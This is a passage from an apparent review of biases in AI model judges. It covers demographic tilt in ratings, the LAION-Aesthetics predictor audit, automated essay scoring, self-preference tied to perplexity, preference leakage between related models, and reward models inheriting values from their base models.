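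Even the consistent difference is partly due to noise. In POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.67 with White raters' averages and 0.42 with Black raters' averages. But about 79% of the raters were White and 13% were Black, with roughly eight ratings per comment, so a White average typically comes from six or seven people and a Black average from one or two. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, which is a guess, then by the reliability formula for averages, the correlation for a judge with no preference for either group would drop from 0.67 with White averages to between 0.43 and 0.53 with Black averages, which is at least half of the gap. Occhipinti and colleagues' comparison, which used equal numbers of raters, suggests that there is a real gap, but a smaller one than the raw correlations imply.

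Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They used three models and three prompts to label toxicity, offensiveness and politeness in four datasets. The estimated chance that a model agreed with a member of a given group was always between 0.46 and 0.55. The models agreed more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters on the NLPositionality posts. The amount of disagreement among people about a text predicted the model's agreement far better than the raters' demographics did. The choice of model and prompt also mattered.

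Brown and colleagues infer that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern, but their data can't fully support that because they combined all non-White raters into one group. In the politeness ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues analysed, which come from the same source, Black raters scored emails above the overall average and Asian raters scored them below it. Combining the two groups can hide how each differs from White raters.

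Small samples can also hide differences. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), none of 21 exploratory tests found a difference in model error between groups that was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. But some groups could have had as few as 30 labels. If the model's error rate is about 30%, the estimate for a group that small has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points, so the tests could easily have missed a gap of five or ten points.

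Most of this work concerns offensive or impolite language, where a person's background may matter more than it does for poems or paintings. Few studies compare groups on taste, and AesBiasBench is the most extensive of those described here. The evidence supports a modest tilt in models' ratings towards those of White and college-educated raters on some tasks, but it doesn't show that a model's rating of a poem mainly reflects those groups' taste.

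### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

The premise about an unfair sample is easier to examine for one widely used evaluator of images, because researchers know a good deal about who rated its training data. LAION, a non-profit organization that publishes open datasets, built a predictor that scores how much people will like an image. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, its founder, Christoph Schuhmann (2022), describes how it works. An existing model called CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers, x. The predictor multiplies each number by a learned weight, w, and adds up the results:

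score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + constant

Training sets the weights so that the scores match people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they like an image. Some more complex versions predicted these ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann preferred the images this one ranked highest.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings through public documents, including an unlisted video. They came from three datasets:

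| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210.1 | users of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

The predictor learned from one average score per image, regardless of how many people had rated that image. A single rating in Simulacra therefore counted about 175 times as much as a single rating in AVA. Fifty volunteers gave 87% of the Simulacra ratings, so they determined the scores of roughly 30% of all the training images. This is very close to the pooled preference from an unrepresentative sample that the four-premise argument describes. LAION later sought more raters. In *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky describe the three datasets as limited.

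Schuhmann ran the predictor on 2.37 billion web images with English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or more, and researchers used these to train the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Only 625,000 scored at least 6.5, and other researchers have used those to fine-tune generators. Besides the aesthetic filter, language skewed the training data. According to the developers' model card, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1*, the training images mostly had English descriptions, and the model can reinforce social biases.

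Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 6,191 images of art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored 6 or more. On WikiArt, an online collection of mostly modern Western art, the predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of street scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí.

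Taylor and colleagues describe the predictor's taste as imperial, realist and male. The preference for realism is clear, but the museum scores don't separate a preference for Western culture from the effect of medium. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of any department, and only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5. The predictor seems to score flat pictures higher than photographs of objects, which alone would lower the scores of many cultures' work. Comparing paintings only with paintings, and pots only with pots, would help separate medium from culture.

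The description of the predictor's taste as male comes partly from captions. Images whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to score at least 6.5, and images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. This could reflect a preference for pictures of women, or for the kinds of photograph whose captions mention them.

Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026), in *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, did control for medium, but they studied the artist's gender rather than culture. They measured how strongly CLIP associated 743 works from the same museum with phrases about masterpieces, quality and influence. Men's and women's works scored about the same, with or without the controls. But medium, period, shape and gender together explained less than 2% of the variation in scores, so Singh and colleagues think the test may not be sensitive enough to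 detect a bias. The study also left out 618 works with no identifiable male or female artist. About 70% of these were textiles, ceramics or woodwork, and unsigned work by women may be common among them.

Nobody in these audits asked people from different countries to rate the same images. The audits show what the predictor prefers, but we can only infer whose taste that is from who the raters were. The inference is strongest for the contest photographers, who supplied most of the images and whose site would plausibly reward attractive, realistic pictures. Simulacra's documentation says its raters lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy", which doesn't seem to fit Cortès's scenes of Paris. The taste isn't that of professional designers, since the predictor matched the designers in TASTE no better than chance.

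### Whether such filters narrow what people make

Taylor and colleagues predict that filtering with this predictor will make generators worse at art from cultures whose work it scores low, and less useful to artists who want strange or abstract images. For this to happen, the filter must remove such images, the generator must then produce them less often or less well, and its users must therefore make less art of that kind.

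The audit supports only the first step, and mainly for the strictest filter. Stable Diffusion's first version used a cut-off of 5, which let through almost a thousand times as many images as a cut-off of 6.5. The abstract paintings on WikiArt all scored below 6, but their median was 4.94, so probably almost half would have passed at 5. The museum's images of Islamic art had a median of 4.56, so fewer than half would have passed.

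Evidence for the later steps is thin, so a narrower culture is a reasonable prediction but not yet a documented harm. Artists complain that newer image generators have become too realistic, but developers may also have aimed for realism because customers like it. A direct test would be to train two generators on the same number of images, one on a filtered set and the other on a random set, and compare what they produce. Showing an effect on culture would also require a record of what people made with each. Companies now reveal little about their training data, so it is unclear which current systems were trained on images filtered this way.

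### Essay marking

The effects on people are easier to document when a score goes to a particular person, as in experiments on whether language models mark students' writing unfairly. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes a test in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the student. Mentions of a low income or a struggling public school were associated with lower marks. But a teacher could remove this cue by leaving out the description, and the model is now old.

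Other results are mixed. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports larger scoring errors for non-native English speakers when the model correctly identified them as non-native, although the effect changed direction between sets of essays. It found no clear overall difference by gender. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) generally found no bias against English learners when models scored written science answers. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) suggests that models may be strict about spelling and grammar because they default to a native speaker's standard, but doesn't test this explanation.

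Schools already use automated marking. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) write in *The black box of AI assessment* that their company, No More Marking, has used AI judges in its writing assessments for a year. The best-documented effects on students come from an older kind of system in Texas, which has used an automated engine to score written answers in its state school tests (STAAR) since December 2023. Officials say the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT. Developers built it from thousands of human-marked answers to give the score a human would.

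Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that thousands of reading scores rose after people marked the answers again. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), schools made 64,489 rescoring requests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Menchaca (2026) also reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that the state would raise the official grades of 11 districts and schools after the rescoring.

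These errors had real consequences, but they don't show that the engine was worse than human markers. Computers had given 58% of the scores that went up, and people had given the other 42%. People review about a quarter of all scores. If they also originally marked about a quarter, their scores went up at a higher rate than the engine's. However, people may get the hardest answers, and schools choose which scores to challenge. The totals also don't show bias against any group of students. Corrections depend partly on schools asking for them, so a student whose school made no request probably kept the original score, even if a second marker would have raised it.

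## Controlled tests of what model judges prefer

A model judge's own preferences are easiest to see when the options give it little other basis for choosing. Researchers have therefore tested models on choices with no right answer, and on pairs where one option looks familiar and the other is correct.

### Numbers, baby names and invented cities

Blumer and colleagues asked models such as Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini which of two short items they preferred. Five models chose between numbers below 1,000 and between common American first names, and four of them also chose between invented city names that Gemini 2.5 Flash had generated. For each type of item, the researchers arranged about 200 items in a random circle and paired neighbours to get 200 pairs. They showed each pair in both orders under 50 wordings of the question, so each model made 20,000 comparisons per type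 of item.

The 29 features examined include whether a number is prime and whether a name starts with a vowel. A feature's win rate is how often the model picks the item with more of that feature, excluding pairs where both items have the same amount. A rate of 0.5 means no preference.

| Item favoured by the feature | Win rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Larger number | 0.70–0.79 |
| Prime number | 0.60–0.73 |
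| Name more popular for babies born in 2020 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Name more popular for babies born in 1960 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Name more common in the whole population | 0.45–0.52 |
| Name starting with a vowel | 0.60–0.76 |
| Name shown first | 0.51–0.82 |
| Longer city name | 0.39–0.43 |

A model that ranked the items in an arbitrary fixed order would also produce win rates that differ from 50% by chance. To measure how much, Blumer and colleagues generated 25,000 arbitrary rankings and calculated the win rates each would produce. In three example rankings, the larger number won between 41% and 55% of pairs, below the models' 70% or more.

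The researchers also built pairs that differed in one feature and were otherwise as alike as possible. In these matched pairs, being more popular in 2020 raised a name's chance of winning by 25 to 36 percentage points. The results for round numbers conflict. Multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of the original pairs, but in the matched pairs, being a multiple of 10 raised a number's chance of winning by 31 to 35 points. Some other figures come from very few pairs. For example, Gemini 3 Flash chose the name with more rare letters (Q, X or V) 97% of the time, but only about 12 of the 200 pairs differed in this way.

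### How the wording changes the choice

All 50 questions were meant to ask the same thing, and a language model wrote most of them by paraphrasing "Which of these two names do you prefer?" One of them, "which one would you put first?", made Gemini 2.5 Flash choose almost entirely by alphabetical or numerical order, which is a reasonable reading of the question. Other effects are harder to explain, such as a tendency to choose whichever option came first when the question was phrased as a command ("Please identify…").

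Wording accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variance in verdicts, depending on the model and the type of item. It mattered most for Claude Haiku 4.5's choices between numbers. Its effect on Gemini 3 Flash's choices between numbers and between names was too small to distinguish from chance.

In an earlier round that covered every possible pair, the researchers looked for the ranking that contradicted the fewest verdicts. When they pooled all the wordings, the best ranking contradicted 7% of verdicts on names and 17% on numbers. For numbers, the best ranking contradicted only 0.2% of verdicts when the question was "which one would you put first?", compared with a third when it was which number the model would "personally fancy". The most consistent verdicts came from a question that the model could answer by sorting. A developer who chose a prompt for its consistency could end up with a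 judge that applies a simple rule instead of the intended standard.

### Human fashion and preferences with no obvious audience

The models' preference for names popular in 2020 resembles the taste of recent parents, who chose those names, or of recent writing about baby names. It isn't simply a preference for common names, because the models chose the name with more living bearers only about half the time. It also doesn't look like an average over generations, since the favourites of 1960 usually lost. All the names were among the 100 most common for women or men, though, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones.

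The preference for initial vowels may belong to the same fashion, which includes names such as Olivia and Emma. Models also leaned towards soft-sounding names, including for invented cities. People might share this preference, since they associate soft sounds such as "bouba" with round shapes and hard sounds such as "kiki" with spiky ones. But that association doesn't show which city name they would choose.

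The preferences for larger numbers and for primes are harder to match to a human audience. Models might have learned to prefer larger numbers from text in which higher scores and larger sums are usually better. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name shown first 82% of the time, a position bias unrelated to the names themselves. But Blumer and colleagues did not ask people to make any of these choices, so sorting the preferences into human and non-human is a guess. Giving the same pairs to people of different ages would test that guess and show whether the models' taste in names matches one generation's.

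Models also favour particular options when told to pick at random. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models 200 choices among equivalent options, half in text and half in images, and repeated each choice 50 times. They scored randomness from 0 (always picking the same option) to 1 (picking all options equally often). A model that picks one of four options 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time scores 0.12. On the English text choices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.11 and Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.78. Kimi's score fell to 0.18 on equivalent choices in Chinese.

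People are also bad at choosing randomly, so low scores aren't unique to machines. But a low score matters when a model has to judge two equally good poems. The model may pick the same one every time, and a developer could wrongly conclude that this poem is better.

### Predictable text and self-preference

A familiarity preference is a judge's tendency to favour text or images that are typical or easy for it to predict. For text, researchers usually measure predictability by perplexity. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the tokens before it, then

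perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens in a line probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The line's perplexity is about 2.8, so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model. A familiarity preference could therefore explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on chatbot answers that people had already compared in pairs. They first measured self-preference as the difference between two rates:

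- how often the judge picks its own answer when people preferred that answer
- how often it picks the other answer when people preferred the other

For GPT-4 these were 94.5% and 42.5%, a difference of 0.52 and the largest among eight models.

This measure can find self-preference where there is none. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and that people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, because most of those votes would be mistakes. It would get a score of 0.67 without favouring either model. Similarly, a weak model that judged accurately would tend to get a negative score, and three of the weaker models did get negative scores.

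The perplexity test doesn't depend on this measure. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. Four of the six open models in the main test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, as did several Llama models in a follow-up. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written the predictable answer. The researchers conclude that familiarity is the main cause of self-preference.

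Part of the gap between model judges and people could come from noise in the human votes. If people sometimes vote carelessly, their votes will follow any feature less closely than a consistent judge's verdicts do, even if people and judges value it equally. More predictable answers may also be clearer, and the researchers didn't vary predictability while keeping quality fixed.

Newer results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines how judges compare answers in different languages. The difference in perplexity between two answers had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

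*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, meaning those with the lowest perplexity. Judges still favoured their own work on programming problems, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 would mean no self-preference. On health questions the ratio was only 1.03. The programming ratio rose to 1.88 when the judge correctly identified an output as its own, so recognizing its own work may influence a judge in ways that perplexity doesn't capture.

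These tests used fully trained judges, so they don't show when in training the preference arises. Nik Khah and Bahreini find that post-training barely changes a judge's preference for predictable writing.

### When self-preference is an error

When a model judge prefers its own answer to a mathematics problem, researchers can check whether it chose correctly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. To separate justified from harmful self-preference, they used pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

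Strong models were mostly justified in preferring their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem in these pairs, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because its own answer was the wrong one in perhaps only 4% of these pairs. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

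A poem has no answer key that could separate the two kinds. If a model writes in the style it rates highest, ranking its own poems first is consistent. This preference is an error only relative to a target, such as a prize committee's verdicts. Researchers can then test whether the model favours its own poems more than the committee does.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses this kind of comparison, measuring how far a judge's scores for its own answers exceed reference judgements of their quality. The excess was 2.5% when Llama-3.1-8B compared its translations with those of another small model, and it tended to be smaller for larger models. For matters of taste, however, the result depends on who supplies the reference judgements.

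### AI-written fiction

Tutone and colleagues compared the scores of one judge, an open model, with those of human readers on 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 written by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither the readers nor the judge was told who had written each story. Both scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. The table shows four of these.

| Quality | Readers: human-written | Readers: AI-written | Judge: human-written | Judge: AI-written |
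|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The judge scored the AI-written stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, while readers did so on only two, elaboration and authenticity. Tutone and colleagues describe the judge's scoring as a strong bias towards AI-written stories and call it self-preference. But other models wrote the stories, so the judge seems to favour an AI style in general rather than its own work.

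Significance tests exaggerate the contrast. For creativity, the gap between AI-written and human-written stories was about 0.1 points for both the readers and the judge. The judge's gap was significant only because its scores varied much less. The bias is probably real, since the judge's gap was larger than the readers' on nine of the 11 qualities, most clearly for novelty. Its size is hard to measure because the judge gave nearly everything close to full marks, which left little room to score the AI-written stories higher on creativity.

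The judge's scores for all 11 qualities fell as perplexity rose. The link was moderate for novelty and originality, which one might expect to rise with perplexity because original stories should be harder to predict. However, AI-written stories tend to be more predictable and scored higher, so the judge could be responding to something else about them. Readers' scores also fell slightly as perplexity rose, so the preference for predictable stories is partly human.

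The judge may also be rewarding other features, such as plot. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports on an analysis of more than 50,000 AI-generated stories, which tended to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot. They also resembled each other more than human stories did. A judge that prefers explicit themes and tidy plots would favour these stories even without recognizing them as AI-written.

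In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers with advanced training and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from prompts and examples, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons, while lay judges consistently preferred the AI version. After the researchers trained the models on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. A model judge that favours AI writing may therefore agree with lay readers but not with experts, and its agreement with experts can change with the model that produced the writing.

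### Typical images against correct ones

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, wrote prompts that name only a broad category and built pairs of images in which the more familiar option is wrong. One prompt asks for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind the animal. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

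Language models wrote the descriptions, image generators made images from them, and two other models removed any image that didn't match its own description. This left 45,400 pairs showing animals, objects or people. For people, "typical" means fitting a stereotype, such as one linking nationality to wealth. The correct and incorrect images scored almost the same on automatic measures of visual quality.

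Six people and a range of automatic scorers then judged 900 of the pairs. The table shows how often they chose the correct image.

| Evaluator | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text according to CLIP, the model behind the LAION predictor. If the branch had not affected its scores, it would have chosen correctly about half the time. Its 25% accuracy on animals suggests that it scored the wrong image higher because that image was more typical.

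GPT-5's result is less clear because Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures. A judge that gave both images in every pair the same score would get 0%, even if it had no preference for typical images. GPT-5's 56% could reflect a mix of ties, missed details and a preference for typical images. Asking it to choose one image from each pair, with the pair shown in both orders, would help separate these.

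HPSv2 is an earlier version of the scorer that did best in TASTE, and it was also trained on human preferences, so its low accuracy might reflect human taste. The six people were asked which image matched the prompt, not which they liked, and many people would rather look at a cat than a cockroach. The test shows that HPSv2 is unreliable for checking whether an image follows instructions, but not that its scores conflict with human preferences.

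Roy and colleagues also trained a scorer on similar pairs, and it chose correctly 91% to 98% of the time. But the less typical image was correct in every training pair, so the scorer could have simply learned to prefer unusual images, which would replace one bias with its opposite. Its choices agreed with the human majority only slightly more often than chance.

### Favouring related models

A judge can also favour the work of a model that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other on new questions.

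The preference leakage score for a pair of judges is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student.

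The two judges in a pair saw the same answers, so they can't both have been following the same human average when each favoured its own student. But the score doesn't show which judge was biased. If Gemini favoured its own student and the other two judges were neutral, both pairs that include Gemini would still have positive scores and the third would be near zero, which is roughly what Li and colleagues found.

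The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same series as the original models, and to 2.8% when they were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, from older series. The effect also depended on the training method. When students learned from the judge's preferences between answers instead of imitating its answers, the score was only 5.2%.

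The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, so they were probably responding to style without identifying its source. To test this, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. Removing the style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. The rewriting may also have changed the quality of the answers, but the test is still more direct evidence than a correlation.

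Leakage was weakest for mathematics and stronger for writing and other questions without a single right answer. When both answers are acceptable, style can affect the verdict more. A company that trains a story-writing model on one chatbot's stories and then uses the same chatbot to judge it should therefore expect an inflated score.

### When different models agree

Agreement between models from different developers about which works are better does not by itself show that they have all learned general human taste. *Understanding Machine Taste* measured such agreement on 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Models that process audio judged pairs of songs by the same group, and models that process images judged pairs of its videos without sound. Each model compared every pair five times in each order, and the researchers turned the results into rankings.

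They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.137 to 0.427 for songs, depending on the group, and from 0.470 to 0.769 for videos. These figures aren't directly comparable, because W depends on the number of rankings, k. The average correlation between two rankings is

average correlation = (k × W − 1) / (k − 1)

There were six audio models and 28 video models, counting different sizes and reasoning modes separately. The average correlations were therefore between −0.04 and 0.31 for songs and between 0.45 and 0.76 for videos. In the Vienna study, two women's judgments of abstract art correlated at about 0.2. The comparison is loose, since music videos may be easier to agree on and the models' repeated verdicts contain less noise.

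Most of the 28 video models are related, so their judgments are not independent. Twenty-four are versions of Qwen or InternVL, and the InternVL3.5 and MiniCPM models are built on Qwen language models. Even unrelated models may have learned from the same web pages and from each other's output.

Shared influences of this kind can make judges agree for reasons other than human taste. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of the human average (20% of the variance), a bias that all models share (50%), and noise particular to that judge (30%). Any two judges then correlate at 0.7, but each correlates with the human average at only √0.2, or about 0.45. Averaging many judges removes the noise but not the shared bias, so the correlation with the human average cannot exceed √(0.2 / 0.7), or about 0.53. The judges would agree with each other just as much if the human average made up 50% of the variance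 and the shared bias 20%.

In Blumer and colleagues' tests, all five models, from four different companies, preferred larger numbers. This shows that models can agree even where a common human taste seems unlikely.

The K-pop study's only comparison with an audience uses YouTube views about a week after release. The video models' combined ranking correlated with views at 0.66 for Aespa, 0.41 for Twice and 0.36 for IVE, and only the Aespa correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Views also depend on a group's fame at the time and on promotion, and a large budget could make a video both more polished and more widely watched. A better test would be to have a broad sample of people rate the same silent videos.

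Disagreement between models is more informative. If two judges each correlated at 0.8 with the average human ranking, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.28. Ten of the 15 pairs of audio models averaged less than that. Two versions of the same Qwen model, one with written reasoning and one without, correlated at −0.09. In each of those ten pairs, at least one model's rankings must therefore have matched the average listener's taste only loosely or not at all.

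## Training experiments on where a judge's biases come from

Tests on a finished judge can show that it favours typical images or AI-written stories, but not where the preference came from. It could have come from the web text, the example answers, the preference labels, the training algorithm or even the random order of the examples. Judges from different companies usually differ in all of these.

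Comparing a finished model with its own base model doesn't show where a bias came from either. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested two open models for belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. On one version of the test, scored from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no bias, the base versions of OLMo-7B and T5-11B scored 0.04 and −0.03. After each was fine-tuned on a different set of example answers, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The example answers may have taught the two models opposite biases, or each base model may already have had a bias that it couldn't show until it learned to follow instructions. To find out which, researchers have to change one part of the training and keep the rest fixed.

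### The same preferences on different base models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by Brian Christian and colleagues, uses a method it calls exhaustive token search. The researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. In earlier work with this method, they had noticed that two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their highest scores to different answers. The one built from Google's Gemma favored variants of "Love", and the one built from Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom".

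To test whether this pattern was general, Christian's team used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words concern a person's own goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The team scored 263 of these words with ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, under 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing in the world and half for the worst, in varied wordings.

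When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The Llama models preferred agency only relative to the Gemma models. On average, the Llama models' ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma models' included five communion words and no agency words.

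Comparing these ten models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because their developers used different data and methods. The models also differed in size, with three of the four Gemma models at 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models above 8 billion.

### Log-probabilities as an implicit reward

If the difference came from the base models, it should be visible before any reward-model training. Christian and colleagues ranked the listed nouns by the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to each as an answer. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

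They then compared the two models across the whole shared vocabulary by treating the difference between them as a reward. As in the four-poem example, training ideally multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) before rescaling, so

r(answer) = ln[p_Llama(answer) / p_Gemma(answer)] / β + constant

This is the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, although nobody trained Llama that way. Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 2% of the time, and Llama gives each answer 20% of the time. With β = 1 and the constant left out, the reward is ln(0.20/0.02) ≈ 2.3 for "Freedom" and ln(0.20/0.60) ≈ −1.1 for "Love".

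The raw ratio has a flaw. A stray symbol with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama would get 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ (p_Llama + p_Gemma) × ln(p_Llama / p_Gemma)

In the example, "Freedom" now gets 0.25, "Love" gets −0.44 and the symbol gets almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The weighted score put all ten at the top of the list.

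The score ranked "Freedom" first of 85,517 tokens when applied to the small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma. "Love" came second from last, just above a pair of asterisks used for formatting. Across 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, "Freedom" always scored higher than "Love", and the gap tended to grow with model size. The gap would widen if a larger Gemma model gave the same favourite answer, "Love", more consistently, because the probabilities would move further apart. The growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models hold stronger values.

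### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

For a controlled comparison, Christian's team trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data, including one dataset of about 77,000 preferences, with the same settings and the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama model did so for communion words such as "families".

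With subsets of a second dataset, the gap shrank as the number of preferences grew from 13,000 to 106,000. Llama and Gemma needed about 100,000 preferences or more before the gap largely closed. The source of the preferences made little difference.

Two other results make 100,000 a poor general rule. A reward model built from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and its gap from the Llama model was still there with the most training data. That gap didn't narrow at all during training on the 77,000 preferences. The researchers also found a striking gap between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings as well.

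The controlled models started from instruction-tuned versions, so Meta's and Google's post-training could have caused some of the gap. The evidence that the gap comes from pretraining is that the pretrained models' probabilities show a similar pattern. The training runs also used fixed random seeds and a single prompt for the main comparison, so they don't show how much the gap would vary from run to run.

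A reward model that scores the one-word answer "Freedom" above "Love" may not prefer a poem about emigration to one about marriage. Searches for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens gave similar patterns in the earlier work, but none of these experiments scored whole literary works. They do show that identical preference labels can produce reward models with different values.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, using a task closer to criticism. Each scenario describes somebody who has privately rated a friend's poem, cake or presentation from one to five stars and must tell the friend what they think. The model picks one of eight phrases for the speaker to say, such as "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative,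 being kind and being seen to balance the two.

The experiment used eight models, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two feedback datasets and two algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. By the end, the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the algorithm. These starting models had also been instruction-tuned, so their effect again includes the effect of earlier post-training. The task also supplies the star rating, so it measures how tactfully a model reports an opinion of a poem rather than which opinion it would form.

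### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak's team used a fuller version of this design to explain differences like the one between OLMo and T5. OLMo had learned from a collection of example answers called Tulu-2, and T5 from one called Flan. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each collection separately, three times with different random seeds, which gave 12 models. A bias should be similar across models that share a collection if the example answers cause it, or across models that share a base if the base model causes it.

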